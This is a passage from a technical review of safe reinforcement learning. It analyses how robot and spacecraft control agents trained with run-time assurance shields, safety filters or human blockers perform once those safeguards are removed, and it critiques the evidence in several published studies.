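| 3D docking | No RTA | 0.35 | 0.27 | 149 |
| 3D docking | No RTA, violation penalty | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| 3D docking | RTA alone | 0.50 | 0.44 | 152 |
| 3D docking | RTA, intervention penalty | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.2 |

The pendulum is a weak test because the reward already favours the safest position, as in Markgraf and colleagues' experiments. PPO learned to keep the pendulum upright without any RTA. By the end of training, none of the agents in the table's pendulum rows triggered the RTA.

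In docking, by contrast, the agent gains by hurrying. PPO discounted later rewards by a factor of about 0.989 a step, so a successful docking is worth roughly three times as much if it comes 100 steps sooner. Unless something penalises speeding, the best policy without an RTA will speed. A learner that ignores the RTA has no reason to slow down, and one that adapts to the RTA can rely on it to limit its speed.

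In 2D docking, the agents trained with RTA alone succeeded in 92% of episodes with the RTA on and 34% with it off, which shows clear dependence. The agents that had never trained with an RTA showed a similar fall, from 73% to 27%. Hamilton and colleagues' own results therefore contradict their claim that this kind of dependence can only arise in agents trained with RTA. Both kinds of agent do worse without the RTA because it slows reckless craft, which helps them dock whether or not they trained with it.

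It is fairer to compare the agents trained with RTA alone to those trained with no safety measure when the RTA is off for both. The RTA-trained agents then docked slightly more often, at 0.34 against 0.27, and broke the speed limit about as much. Training with the RTA had taught them almost nothing about the limit, but it hadn't made them noticeably worse either. They were far worse than the agents that trained without RTA and lost points for each real violation, which broke the limit about once per episode and did equally well with the RTA on or off.

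### Docking above the speed limit

Hamilton and colleagues judge dependence by the agent's return and success rate, neither of which directly measures safety. The most striking example comes from 2D docking, where PPO agents trained with the explicit simplex RTA alone succeeded in 85% of episodes with the RTA on and 83% with it off. By success rate, these agents don't depend on the RTA, but with it off they broke a safety rule on 155 of the 230 steps in an average episode.

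A craft can speed for most of the trip and still arrive slowly enough because the docking test only checks its speed inside the last 20 metres. At full thrust, it can brake from 1 metre a second to 0.2 in about ten seconds. If it kept exactly to the limit, the trip from 125 metres would take about 310 one-second simulation steps, so an agent that docks in much less time must have been speeding.

Obeying the speed limit doesn't guarantee success either. The limit at 20 metres is about 0.24 metres a second, and a craft that crosses the line at that speed crashes. The agent could therefore fail even if the RTA enforced the limit perfectly.

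The projection RTAs gave a similar result in 2D when Hamilton and colleagues combined them with an intervention penalty. With the explicit version, success fell only from 0.93 to 0.80 when the RTA was turned off, which looks like mild dependence, but violations averaged 153 per episode. Agents trained without RTA but with the violation penalty docked less often, in 0.69 of episodes, but averaged only 1.2 violations. Ranking agents only by success with the RTA off would therefore favor those that broke the speed limit for much of the trip.

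Agents trained with projection RTAs and no penalty had the sharpest falls in the experiment when the RTA was turned off, from 0.96 to 0.23 with the explicit version and from 0.96 to 0.19 with the implicit one. They were also the best agents in 2D docking while the RTA was on, so choosing among the unpenalised agents by shielded performance would have selected the ones that did worst without the shield.

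### Why the penalty worked in 3D and failed in 2D

With the implicit simplex RTA, the intervention penalty seems to have removed dependence on the RTA in 3D docking (0.89 with it on, 0.92 with it off) but not in 2D (0.73 with it on, 0.46 with it off). Hamilton and colleagues attribute such differences to chance, but the reward function may explain them instead.

The reward function includes two safety penalties. The agent loses 0.001 for each step on which the RTA intervenes and at least 0.1 for each step on which the craft exceeds the speed limit. A successful docking earns 1, plus a little for each metre of progress. If the RTA always acts before the craft exceeds the limit, only the smaller penalty applies. The 2D agents averaged 108 interventions with the RTA on, which would then reduce the reward by about 0.11 in total, so an agent would lose little by relying on the RTA to keep it under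 the limit. If the RTA lets the craft exceed the limit first, the penalty for each speeding step is at least 100 times as large.

The test returns, which include both penalties, show which of these happened. Without the speeding penalty, an agent can lose little more than 3 points per episode. In 3D, agents trained with the implicit simplex RTA alone averaged −33 with the RTA on, so their craft must have been speeding even though the RTA was supposed to prevent it. In 2D, agents trained the same way averaged +2, which is too high for their craft to have been speeding. The penalised agents had therefore probably received the larger penalty many times during training in 3D, but only the smaller one in 2D.

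The explicit simplex RTA fits this account. It let unpenalised craft exceed the speed limit in both docking tasks. In both tasks, the penalised agents finished training with about one violation per episode and no loss of success when the RTA was switched off. Hamilton and colleagues recommend this RTA for training because it intervenes late and leaves the agent more room to explore. Some of that exploration seems to have been above the speed limit, where the agent could learn the consequences of speeding. This may also explain why the unpenalised agents docked as well without this RTA as with it, since they had already practised arriving fast and braking.

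The projection RTAs fit the explanation less well. In 2D they too let unpenalised agents exceed the speed limit, yet the penalised agents still depended on them. These agents may have learned to exceed the limit only by amounts the RTA could fully correct, which would have avoided the larger penalty. The explanation also assumes that training in the penalised configurations applied both penalties, as the reward table implies. Hamilton and colleagues did not vary the size of the penalty, leaving that for later work.

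### The role of the seed

When Hamilton and colleagues say that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the RTA, they partly mean that individual agents differ. They say that among ten agents trained the same way, the random seed determined which became dependent. Their evidence is that success rates have larger standard deviations once the RTA is off.

Those standard deviations can't support the claim. For an outcome that is either success or failure, the standard deviation follows from the success rate $p$ alone:

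$$\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

A success rate of 0.92 gives a standard deviation of 0.27 and a rate of 0.34 gives 0.47, which are exactly the reported figures. The standard deviation would be 0.47 whether three or four of the ten agents always docked and the rest never did, or every agent docked a third of the time. Only the results for each seed could distinguish these cases. The difference matters to a designer, who in the first case could train ten agents and keep the good ones.

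Other results in the appendix give better evidence that chance matters. Hamilton and colleagues trained a new batch of agents without RTA or penalty alongside each of the four kinds of RTA. The paper describes no difference in set-up between these batches, but their success rates in 2D docking with the RTA off were 0.47, 0.37, 0.27 and 0.20. A gap of 0.2 between two training methods could therefore easily be due to chance. The fall from 0.92 to 0.34 is more reliable because both figures come from the same ten agents.

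### PPO, SAC and corrected actions

Hamilton and colleagues found dependence more often with PPO than with SAC, and concluded that on-policy methods also gain more from training with RTA. When an RTA steers PPO towards success, PPO can learn from that success. SAC is designed to explore actions it has rarely tried, and an RTA stops it from trying the ones near the safety limit.

The docking results are weak evidence of how much SAC depends on an RTA, because SAC hardly learned to dock. Its highest success rate under any conditions was 0.11, so removing the RTA could hardly lower it. Hamilton and colleagues note that the reward had been tuned for PPO. The SAC agents did become less safe without the RTA. In 2D docking with the implicit simplex RTA alone, they needed 46 interventions per episode with the RTA on and committed 357 violations with it off, while their average return fell from 0.5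 to −49. SAC agents trained with no safety measures committed nearly as many violations, 312.

On the pendulum, SAC learned well under every configuration. The reported averages imply that exactly one of the 1,000 unshielded episodes by agents trained with RTA alone ended in a fall, after seven steps.

Recording the corrected action had opposite effects on the two algorithms. SAC pendulum agents trained this way stayed upright without the RTA. PPO agents trained the same way needed 28 interventions per episode with the RTA on and fell after an average of 65 steps with it off. In docking, PPO with corrected actions succeeded in at most 3 per cent of episodes, with or without the RTA.

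Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration near the boundary. The choice of algorithm also matters, because a backup controller's actions are poor data for an on-policy method. Training on such data also does nothing to make extreme proposals more moderate, which is the action-aliasing problem again. In 2D docking with the explicit simplex RTA, the average correction for these agents was about 13, although each thrust command can only range from −1 to 1.

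### A drone trained to keep its filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, varied the size of the penalty, though their purpose was to get the best performance from a drone that would always fly with a safety filter, their term for a projection shield. Adding a filter to a finished policy often causes chattering, in which the policy repeatedly drives the drone toward a limit and the filter forces it back, so that the drone jerks. Training with the filter lets the policy adjust to it.

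They changed the training of a PPO agent in three ways. The filter corrected actions during training, and the agent stored its original proposed action with the outcome of the corrected one. The reward included the usual squared-distance penalty for corrections, with weight $\alpha$. Each episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe way to continue.

A small simulated quadrotor had five seconds to fly a figure of eight. The position limits were 5 per cent tighter than the path, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break them. The drone earned up to 1 point per step for staying near the path, for a maximum of 250. The table gives average returns, excluding all penalties, over five training runs and 100 starting points.

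| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Jerkiness of commands, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 4.7 |
| All three changes, $\alpha=0.1$ | 213 | 11 | 9.4 |
| All three changes, $\alpha=1$ | 214 | 31 | 7.5 |
| All three changes, $\alpha=10$ | 211 | 211 | 3.8 |
| All three changes, $\alpha=100$ | 202 | 202 | 3.0 |

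The four agents trained with the filter performed similarly while it was on, with returns between 202 and 214 and a standard deviation of about 14. When it was turned off, two of them could barely follow the path and the other two flew it as well as before. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reasonably highlight a weight of 1, which gave the best filtered return. Someone who thought the filter might one day fail would choose a weight of 10, which lowers the filtered return by less than 2 per cent.

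The contrast also limits what an engineer can infer from falling corrections. If the filter will always be on, smaller corrections are good in themselves, because the drone flies more smoothly and the policy and the filter no longer conflict. As $\alpha$ rose from 0.1 to 1, the commands became less jerky and the filtered return rose slightly, so all the measurements from filtered flight were improving. But the policy at $\alpha=1$ still lost 85 per cent of its return without the filter. At that setting, a correction with a squared size of 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.01 points, on a step worth up to 1 point. At $\alpha=10$ the same correction lowers it by 0.1 points, which is evidently enough to matter.

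With the filter off, the drone kept its performance at the higher values of $\alpha$. Every agent still broke the limits, but less often when $\alpha$ was higher. Returns at $\alpha=10$ also varied more without the filter, with a standard deviation of 50 compared with 14 with it, so some unfiltered flights went much worse than others.

Filtered training had other advantages. Agents trained with all three changes broke the limits on 0.2 per cent of training steps, against 67 to 83 per cent for agents trained without them. In the main comparison, they needed 2.5 times fewer steps of experience to reach a return of 200. But the lightly penalised agents started in safe states and stayed in them during training, so, like the strictly shielded snakes, they had little practice at recovering. This probably explains why they failed so badly without the filter.

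Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew a real quadrotor around a flat figure eight, five times for each kind of agent. The agent trained with the filter and $\alpha=1$ had a return of 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for an agent trained without a filter or penalty and 312 for one trained with a violation penalty. Their results on removing the filter come only from simulation, and they recommend leaving it on.

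### Adding a shield after training

In the drone table, the agents trained without a filter did worse once they had one, and those with no penalty fell from 222 to 200. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, studied this mismatch in five control problems, including a car's cruise control, a voltage converter and an oil pump. They compared agents that trained and operated with a shield against agents that trained without one and received it afterwards. They call the first pre-shielding and the second post-shielding, according to when the shield is added. Brorholt (2022), in *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, points out that an operator may have to add the shield late if someone else supplied the trained agent or retraining would cost too much.

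In the cruise-control problem, a car must follow another as closely as possible without hitting it, and either car may brake or accelerate freely. The agent trained with the shield had an average cost of 6,912. The agent that received the shield only after training had a cost of 11,371 and needed 13.5 interventions on average, even though its training had included a small penalty for safety violations.

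Brorholt and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing which of the available safe actions the shield substituted. Choosing substitutes to minimise cost lowered the cost to 10,768 but raised interventions to 17.4, while choosing them to minimise interventions cut interventions to 11.4 but raised the cost to 11,791. Fewer interventions went with worse driving, and no choice of substitute came close to matching the agent trained with the shield.

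The result is a good reason to train with a shield that will stay on. Brorholt and colleagues never ran the shield-trained agents without the shield, so this is not direct evidence about removing it. Agents trained without a shield still broke the safety rules in operation, and raising the penalty as high as 1,000 made violations rarer but did not eliminate them.

### An ablation that removes more than the shield

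*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda et al., 2026) describes an experiment that sounds like a removal test. Its agents choose a control command and how long to hold it before observing the system again. Longer intervals reduce communication but risk losing control, so an RTA checks whether the predicted next state is safe. If it isn't, the RTA switches to a backup controller and the shortest interval, and the agent loses 100 points.

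Haroon and colleagues report that removing the RTA shortened the average interval from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart balancing a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a simplified quadrotor. But the agents without the RTA appear to have also trained without it, and they never received its penalty. The experiment therefore compares two complete ways of building a controller. It supports training and operating with the RTA, but doesn't show what agents trained with it would do if someone switched it off. The training results also conflict with the preference for on-policy methods in Hamilton and colleagues' study. PPO, an on-policy method, performed poorly on the pendulum, and Haroon and colleagues say their method needs off-policy learning in practice.

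Haroon and colleagues also report a result that bears more closely on removal. When they tested a SAC agent on a full three-dimensional quadrotor, the RTA intervened on 0 per cent of steps, including in tests with the drone's mass 30 per cent above or below normal. If the RTA never acted, the same flights would have gone the same way without it. This result covers only the conditions tested, and Haroon and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

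Hamilton and colleagues' results include cases where intervention counts understate or overstate the violations agents commit without the RTA. In 3D docking, PPO agents trained with the explicit simplex RTA and an intervention penalty triggered no interventions with the RTA on but averaged one violation per episode with it off. The RTA had been overlooking violations that the test counted. In 2D docking, the explicit projection RTA intervened 135 times per episode on agents that committed 1.2 violations per episode with it off.

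## Training designed to let the shield be removed

The experiments with snakes and drones led to advice to leave the shield on, but sometimes that isn't possible. The shield may rely on motion-capture cameras that can't go outdoors with the robot, or on a planner that needs more computing power than the robot carries. Researchers have therefore designed methods that use a safeguard during training but aim for a policy that is safe without it. The methods with the best evidence all penalise the agent in some way for needing the safeguard. There is good evidence that this penalty makes the policy safer, but much less that the safeguard itself does.

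### A limit on rescues

Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) introduced an early method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, modelled on the training wheels that parents fit to a child's bicycle and later remove. An automatic teacher monitors a set of trigger states surrounding the dangerous ones. When the agent enters a trigger state, the teacher moves it to a safe state and training continues from there. The teacher doesn't need to be able to do the task, and it is absent once training ends.

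A rescue has no direct cost in reward. Instead, the agent's training problem includes a limit $\tau$ on the expected number of rescues per episode and a limit $\kappa_i$ on the accidents that the teacher fails to prevent. The learner enforces both by constrained optimisation. Turchetta and colleagues prove that if

$$\tau + \kappa_i \le \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the accident rate the real task allows, then any policy that meets the limits with the teacher present also meets the real limit without it.

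The proof works because the teacher changes nothing until it first steps in. An unsupervised agent can therefore have an accident only in an episode where the teacher would have stepped in or would have failed to prevent the accident. If the teacher never fails and steps in during at most one episode in ten, at most one unsupervised episode in ten can end in an accident.

This covers only agents that meet the limits, and not every agent learns to do so. In one experiment, the agent had to cross a 10 × 10 grid of ice and open water, where a fifth of its moves went sideways. Turchetta and colleagues compared a soft reset, which moves the agent back one step, with a hard reset, which returns it to the start and has a rescue limit of zero. They also let the teacher switch between resets during training. The table gives average results, with every success rate measured without the teacher.

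| Training | Success without the teacher | Accidents in training |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 77% | 3,076 |
| Soft reset next to water | 85% | 0 |
| Soft reset two cells from water | 83% | 0 |
| Hard reset | 0% | 0 |
| Optimised curriculum, soft then hard | 96% | 0 |

Agents trained only with soft resets stopped improving early, because they could recover from mistakes that would be fatal on the real lake. Agents trained only with hard resets never found the goal. Their average return without the teacher was −0.22, with a penalty of 0.01 a step, which suggests that their episodes lasted about 22 steps. The agents trained with the optimised curriculum averaged nearly twice as many steps, so the shorter episodes weren't running out of time. Many of them probably ended in the water, even though the training problem had allowed no rescues.

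The optimised curriculum first used soft resets, which let the agent discover the goal, and then hard resets, which made its mistakes serious setbacks. The agent committed no violations during training, whereas Carr and colleagues' gradual removal of the shield exposed their agent to some real ones.

The comparison with unsupervised agents looks more even in the table than it is. The teacher chose its curriculum by training 30 earlier agents, scoring each one in the original environment with no rescues, and keeping the schedule that did best. Each of those agents in effect went through a removal test. The unsupervised agents had no comparable search, and the table's accident counts leave out any accidents in those tests. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) also contrasts this advance training of the teacher with its own method, which adjusts its safety limits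 as the agent learns.

The optimised curriculum did not produce a clearly better policy on a second task, landing a spacecraft on rugged ground it couldn't sense. Agents trained with the curriculum landed successfully 89.2 per cent of the time without the teacher, compared with 88.5 per cent for agents that never had one. In one batch, the curriculum agents failed 10.5 per cent of their landings and the unsupervised agents failed 7.9 per cent. The large benefit came during training, when agents with the teacher averaged 1.7 failures each and unsupervised agents averaged 1,251.

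Both groups used the same constrained learner, so these results compare training with and without a teacher. They don't show whether the rescues or the limit on rescues improved the policy on the lake. The unsupervised agents incurred penalties only for real accidents, while the supervised agents also incurred them for entering trigger states. An agent with the supervised agents' penalties but no rescues would have separated the two effects.

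### Ending the episode at the first intervention

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, wanted a similar guarantee from an ordinary learning algorithm, with no constraints to enforce. Their method, SAILR, relies on a backup policy $\mu$, such as one that brakes to a halt. For each proposed action $a$, the shield estimates $\bar Q(s,a)$, the discounted probability of an accident if the agent takes that action and the backup policy then takes over. It intervenes when

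$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

that is, when the proposal is riskier than handing over to the backup immediately, by more than a threshold $\eta$.

Suppose braking now leaves a 1 per cent risk, while turning first and then braking leaves a 4 per cent risk. If the shield blocks any action that adds more than 2 percentage points of risk, it blocks the turn. If the robot is already skidding and the risk is 90 per cent either way, the shield doesn't intervene, because braking now would not reduce the risk. A rule based on total risk would take control here and prevent the agent from exploring, with no gain in safety.

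After an intervention, the backup policy guides the robot to safety, but the learner's record of the episode ends at the blocked action with a reward of −1. The learner therefore loses any reward it could have earned in the rest of the episode. An intervention counts as worse than an accident, because all ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an accident yields 0 from then on. In Hamilton and colleagues' docking experiments, by contrast, an intervention carried a penalty of 0.001 and the episode continued.

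The guarantee requires that wherever the shield blocks one action, it permits another. An agent about to trigger an intervention can then always do better by choosing only permitted actions from that point on, because permitted actions never earn less than 0. The best policy for this training problem therefore never triggers the shield, so it behaves the same when the shield is switched off.

A real learner only gets close to the best policy. For that case, Wagener and colleagues prove that the discounted probability of an accident without the shield is at most

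$$\bar Q(d_0,\mu) + \frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon.$$

The first term is the backup policy's estimated risk from the starting states $d_0$, and $\sigma$ allows for error in the risk estimates. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is how far the learned policy's return falls short of the best possible return in the penalised problem.

This last term makes the guarantee hard to use. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return can be as high as 100. A policy that earns 99 when the best policy earns 100 has $\varepsilon = 1$, so the bound allows an accident every time. For the term to add no more than 5 percentage points of risk, the policy must come within 0.05 of the best return, which is unknown in most tasks.

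A larger penalty would strengthen the safety guarantee but weaken the guarantee on task performance. A more general version of the theorem divides $\varepsilon$ by the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 100 would turn a shortfall of 1 into 1 percentage point of risk. The bound on lost reward is a multiple of the probability that the comparison policy would trigger the shield, and that multiple would rise from 101 to 200.

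Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. One earned reward for following a circular path at speed but had to stay in a region smaller than the circle. The other, a running robot called the half-cheetah, had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. In their plots for the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations in training than the constrained methods they compared it with. With a shield that planned several steps ahead, the final policies were also consistently safe without intervention.

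A simpler shield for the half-cheetah used only the predicted height after the next action. It allowed no violations in training, but the policies trained with it were consistently unsafe once it was off. Wagener and colleagues think the agent probably ended up in states where the shield blocked every action. There, the agent incurs the same penalty whatever it proposes, but it keeps the reward it earned on the way, so the penalty may not discourage it from approaching danger. For example, a run that earns 50 points before an unavoidable penalty of 1 scores higher than a careful run that earns 30.

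The backup policy's actions protect the robot during training, but the agent learns nothing from them because the recorded data ends before they begin. In a simulator, ending the episode at each blocked proposal and skipping the rescue would give the learner exactly the same data. The information about safety comes from the rule that decides when to intervene, and the agent learns it through the penalty.

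### Filtering and penalising at the same time

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combined a projection shield with a penalty and tested each part separately. Their shield uses a control barrier function, $h(q)$, which is positive when a robot's position $q$ is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. In their navigation task, $h$ is the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle or wall. The shield requires the robot's velocity $v$ to satisfy

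$$\nabla h(q)\cdot v \ge -\alpha\, h(q).$$

The left side is the rate at which the gap changes, so the condition limits how fast the robot may close it. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, a robot 1 metre from a wall may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and one 10 centimetres away at up to 0.2 metres per second. If a proposed action is faster than this, a short formula gives its projection, so a simulator can filter the actions of thousands of robots at once without solving an optimisation problem at every step. The condition strictly applies to continuous motion, but Yang and colleagues prove that the error from simulating in steps shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter.

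During training, the robot executes the corrected velocity $v_{\text{safe}}$, and the learner adds a further term to the reward:

$$r_{\text{cbf}} = w\Big[\min\big(\nabla h(q)\cdot v + \alpha h(q),\,0\big) + e^{-\lVert v - v_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2/\sigma^2} - 1\Big].$$

Here $v$ is the proposed velocity. The first part penalises a proposal by the amount it breaks the speed condition, and the rest adds a penalty of up to 1, depending on the size of the correction. In the navigation task, $w$ was 100 and $\sigma$ was 0.5. If the robot 1 metre from the wall proposed to approach at 3 metres a second, it would lose about 198 points. Full-speed progress towards the goal earned 20 points a step, so the agent had a strong reason to avoid corrections.

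Yang and colleagues trained four kinds of agent and tested them in 1,000 random layouts, counting a run as a success if the robot reached its goal without a collision. Starting points, goals and obstacles also varied at random during training. The deployed policies used their average action, so exploratory noise did not affect the results.

| Training | Success, shield on | Success, shield off |
|---|---|---|
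| Neither shield nor penalty term | not tested | 51.4% |
| Shield alone | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty term alone | not tested | 91.9% |
| Shield and penalty term | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The agent trained with only the shield succeeded almost every time with the shield on, but its success rate fell by 60 percentage points with the shield off. It then did worse than the agent trained with no added safety measure, as the shielded snakes did. That unprotected agent was a weak comparison, because the penalty for a collision was only 1 point, plus the loss of any reward it could have earned afterwards.

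Almost all the improvement came from the penalty term. Adding the shield during training raised the success rate without the shield by only 0.8 percentage points, less than one standard error for tests of this size. The shield may have contributed more when random disturbances affected the robot's motion. In those tests, the agent trained with both succeeded in 91.7 per cent of layouts, compared with 87.6 per cent for the agent trained with the penalty alone. This gap is about three standard errors, but Yang and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, and that variation was large in Hamilton and colleagues' study.

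During training, the shield prevented violations and helped the agents learn faster. Yang and colleagues describe the combination as giving the policy "direct corrective supervision", because training includes both the proposed action and its correction. But the published algorithm updates the policy only through the reward and does not train it to copy the corrected action, so the correction affects learning mainly as the basis for a penalty. The agent trained with the penalty alone used the same calculation but did not execute the corrected action.

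### The humanoid trials

Yang and colleagues also used both the shield and the penalty to train policies in simulation for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They then ran the policies on the real robot without the shield. On an obstacle course, the robot received commands to walk into obstacles, but it located them with a camera and changed its velocity to avoid them.

The robot also climbed stairs without seeing them, relying on the sensed positions and movements of its own body. The main danger was catching a toe on the next step, and the barrier function measured the foot's distance from it. The robot climbed wooden stairs with steps 14 centimetres high and two outdoor concrete staircases with steps of 14 and 15 centimetres. It also went up and down an indoor staircase with 30-centimetre steps, but when it used a policy trained without the barrier method, it caught its feet and stumbled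 there.

These trials show that a policy trained this way can work on a real robot with no shield running. Yang and colleagues don't state how many trials they ran or how many failed, so the failure rate is unknown. The real surfaces and sensors were new to the policy, but the training had been designed for the same hazards, obstacles and stairs. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the simulated stairs, so it is unclear whether the 30-centimetre steps were outside the training range.

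The trials don't separate the effects of the shield and the penalty either, because no humanoid trained with only one of them. For the stairs, Yang and colleagues also changed the reward for lifting the feet and penalised force on the swinging foot, which may account for part of the difference from the policy that stumbled.

### Copying a shield's decisions

Imitation can also transfer a shield's information. It trains the policy directly on examples of what it should do, so that the policy's choices match a chosen model. Hamilton and colleagues' corrected-action condition differs because it records the executed action in place of the proposed one, which changes the data for reinforcement learning.

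*Safe Reinforcement Learning through Phasic Safety Oriented Policy Optimization* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, 2023) combines imitation with penalties. Its shield is a classifier that learns from accidents which actions are unsafe in which states. When the shield blocks a proposed action, the program stores that action with a penalty and gets another from the policy. A second, auxiliary policy trains on the blocked actions as well as on ordinary experience. The main policy then learns to match the auxiliary policy in states where an action was unsafe, while keeping its existing behaviour elsewhere.

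The information therefore reaches the main policy in two steps, through penalties to the auxiliary policy and then through imitation. This could compensate for the lack of a direct gradient for masked actions. But Dey and colleagues report violation rates only for training, with the shield in place. On a continuous-control lunar lander, 24 per cent of episodes ended in a violation, compared with 42 per cent for proximal policy optimisation with a penalty and no shield. On an inverted pendulum, the figures were 83 and 85 per cent.

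Dey and colleagues did not test the final policies without the shield, or the shield without imitation. Blocking may not have been the main cause of the improvement on the lander, because the shield there blocked an action only if the action's estimated chance of being unsafe reached 100 per cent, so it may have blocked relatively little. Testing the policy without the shield would show whether imitation had made it safer.

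### Blending in a safe controller

In Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, the safeguard's influence falls during training, which might look like a way to phase it out. Their system, AutoSafe, executes a weighted average of the policy's proposal $a$ and a safe controller's action:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}.$$

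The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 well inside the safe region to 1 at its boundary. Cao and colleagues made this increase gradual so that the executed action near the boundary still depends partly on the proposed action, which it would not if the proposal were replaced abruptly.

They compared the two approaches on a cart balancing a pole. The safe controller held the cart at the centre, but the task required balancing the pole up to 20 centimetres away. With abrupt replacement and a target 10 or 20 centimetres off centre, interventions became less frequent at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps. With blending, the average weight on the safe controller kept falling. It also fell when they trained a real cart and pole.

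Cao and colleagues keep the safe controller after training. A fall in the controller's weight doesn't show that the policy could act safely without it, because the system also learns a sharpness parameter that determines how close to the boundary the controller begins to take over. At a point halfway to the boundary, raising this parameter from 1 to 10 can reduce the controller's weight from 0.38 to less than 0.01 even if the policy's proposals stay the same.

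Blending can also encourage exaggerated proposals. If the safe controller has a weight of 0.8 and applies no force, the policy must propose a force of 5 to get an executed force of 1. Training evaluates the executed force, so it favors the larger proposal. If someone then removed the safe controller, the cart would receive a force of 5, or as much of it as the motor could supply.

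## Whether avoidance survives further training and changed environments

A policy that is safe without its shield when training ends may not stay safe, because many agents keep learning after that and their environments change. Carr and colleagues' agents became safer as they learned without a shield, but they were still having accidents to learn from. Once an agent stops having accidents, its new data no longer contain examples of the danger.

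### Forgetting a danger the agent no longer meets

A neural network can lose an ability if it trains for long enough on data that don't exercise it, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) explains how this undoes an agent's avoidance of accidents. A deep Q-learner trains on random samples from a replay buffer of its recent experience. Suppose the buffer holds the last million steps, and the agent falls off a cliff 1,000 times in its first 100,000 steps and then stops falling. Falls make up one in 200 samples at step 200,000 and one in 1,000 at step 1 million. By step 1.1 million, the last fall has left the buffer.

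Once no falls are left in the replay buffer, the network's value for stepping off the cliff depends on what it learns from other experience. A larger penalty for falling doesn't help, because there are no falls in the data to apply it to. A buffer that kept everything would only slow the process, since falls would make up an ever smaller share of the samples. A learner that stores each value separately in a table doesn't have this problem, because each entry stays the same until it is updated.

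Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. A player on a hill steps left or right and earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. A deep Q-learner quickly learned to stay near the top without falling. With further training, it came to always move right and went over the edge. Its policy shifted in that direction because higher ground earned more reward in all the states it still visited while avoiding falls. On the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the same algorithm eventually failed at a constant rate.

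Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts whether a state will lead to an accident within a few steps. Half of this network's training examples always come from a separate store of states that came just before accidents, however rare accidents have become. When the Q-learner updates the value of an action that leads to state $s'$, it subtracts $\lambda F(s')$ from the target, where $F(s')$ is the predicted probability of an accident and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

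With this addition, every agent in Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying accidents more often to an ordinary Q-learner brought no improvement. Lipton and colleagues conclude that the agent needs a warning some way ahead of the accident. The cart and pole results supported this. When the second network warned only in the last five moves, the warnings came too late for the agent to recover, and some agents kept failing. Lipton and colleagues therefore extended the warning zone to 20 moves.

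The results on three Atari games, where each lost life counted as an accident, were more mixed. In *Asteroids*, the agents with intrinsic fear had fewer accidents and earned more reward than the ordinary agent. In *Freeway*, they learned to score, which the ordinary agent never did. In *Seaquest*, they earned more reward but died about as often, possibly because risking a life increased their reward.

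The penalty can also make an agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues prove that it lowers the average reward per step by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the best policy is in the danger zone. In Adventure Seeker, $\lambda$ was 40 and rewards ran from 0 to 1, so if the best policy spent 1 per cent of its time in the zone, the penalty could lower the average reward per step by up to 0.4.

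These agents had no shield, but an agent trained with an intervention penalty should be prone to the same forgetting. It learns from records of blocked proposals as an unshielded agent learns from falls, and these records also disappear from the data once the policy stops making such proposals. A relapse is harmless while the shield is on, because the shield blocks the action and the penalty trains the agent to avoid it again. With the shield off, the agent relearns avoidance from an accident. A masked agent has no learned avoidance to forget, since it never recorded an outcome for the forbidden actions.

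### Human blocking in three Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports this kind of relapse in a shielded agent. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action that would have caused a catastrophe. The person's decisions were then used to train a classifier, the blocker, which took over for another 12 to 24 hours with the game at full speed. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action.

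Because Atari games have no real catastrophes, Saunders and colleagues defined one for each of three games. The catastrophe was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level in *Road Runner*. Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight from the human and then the blocker, agents caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still played well. In *Road Runner*, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

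A human at first blocked a comparison agent's catastrophic actions, and afterwards the agent only received penalties for them. In effect, it kept training without a shield but with an incentive to stay safe. It learned to avoid most catastrophes, but its catastrophe rate didn't seem to be approaching zero in any of the games. The penalty may have been too small in *Space Invaders*, where the algorithm capped it at 1 point, but that can't explain the result in *Pong*, where the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in a whole game.

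Human oversight of the comparison agent also ended early. According to Saunders and colleagues' figures, the person watched about 20,000 observations of *Pong*, during which the agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations. The agent took about 200,000 frames to learn to avoid catastrophes, so removing the human did not test whether avoidance it had already learned would last.

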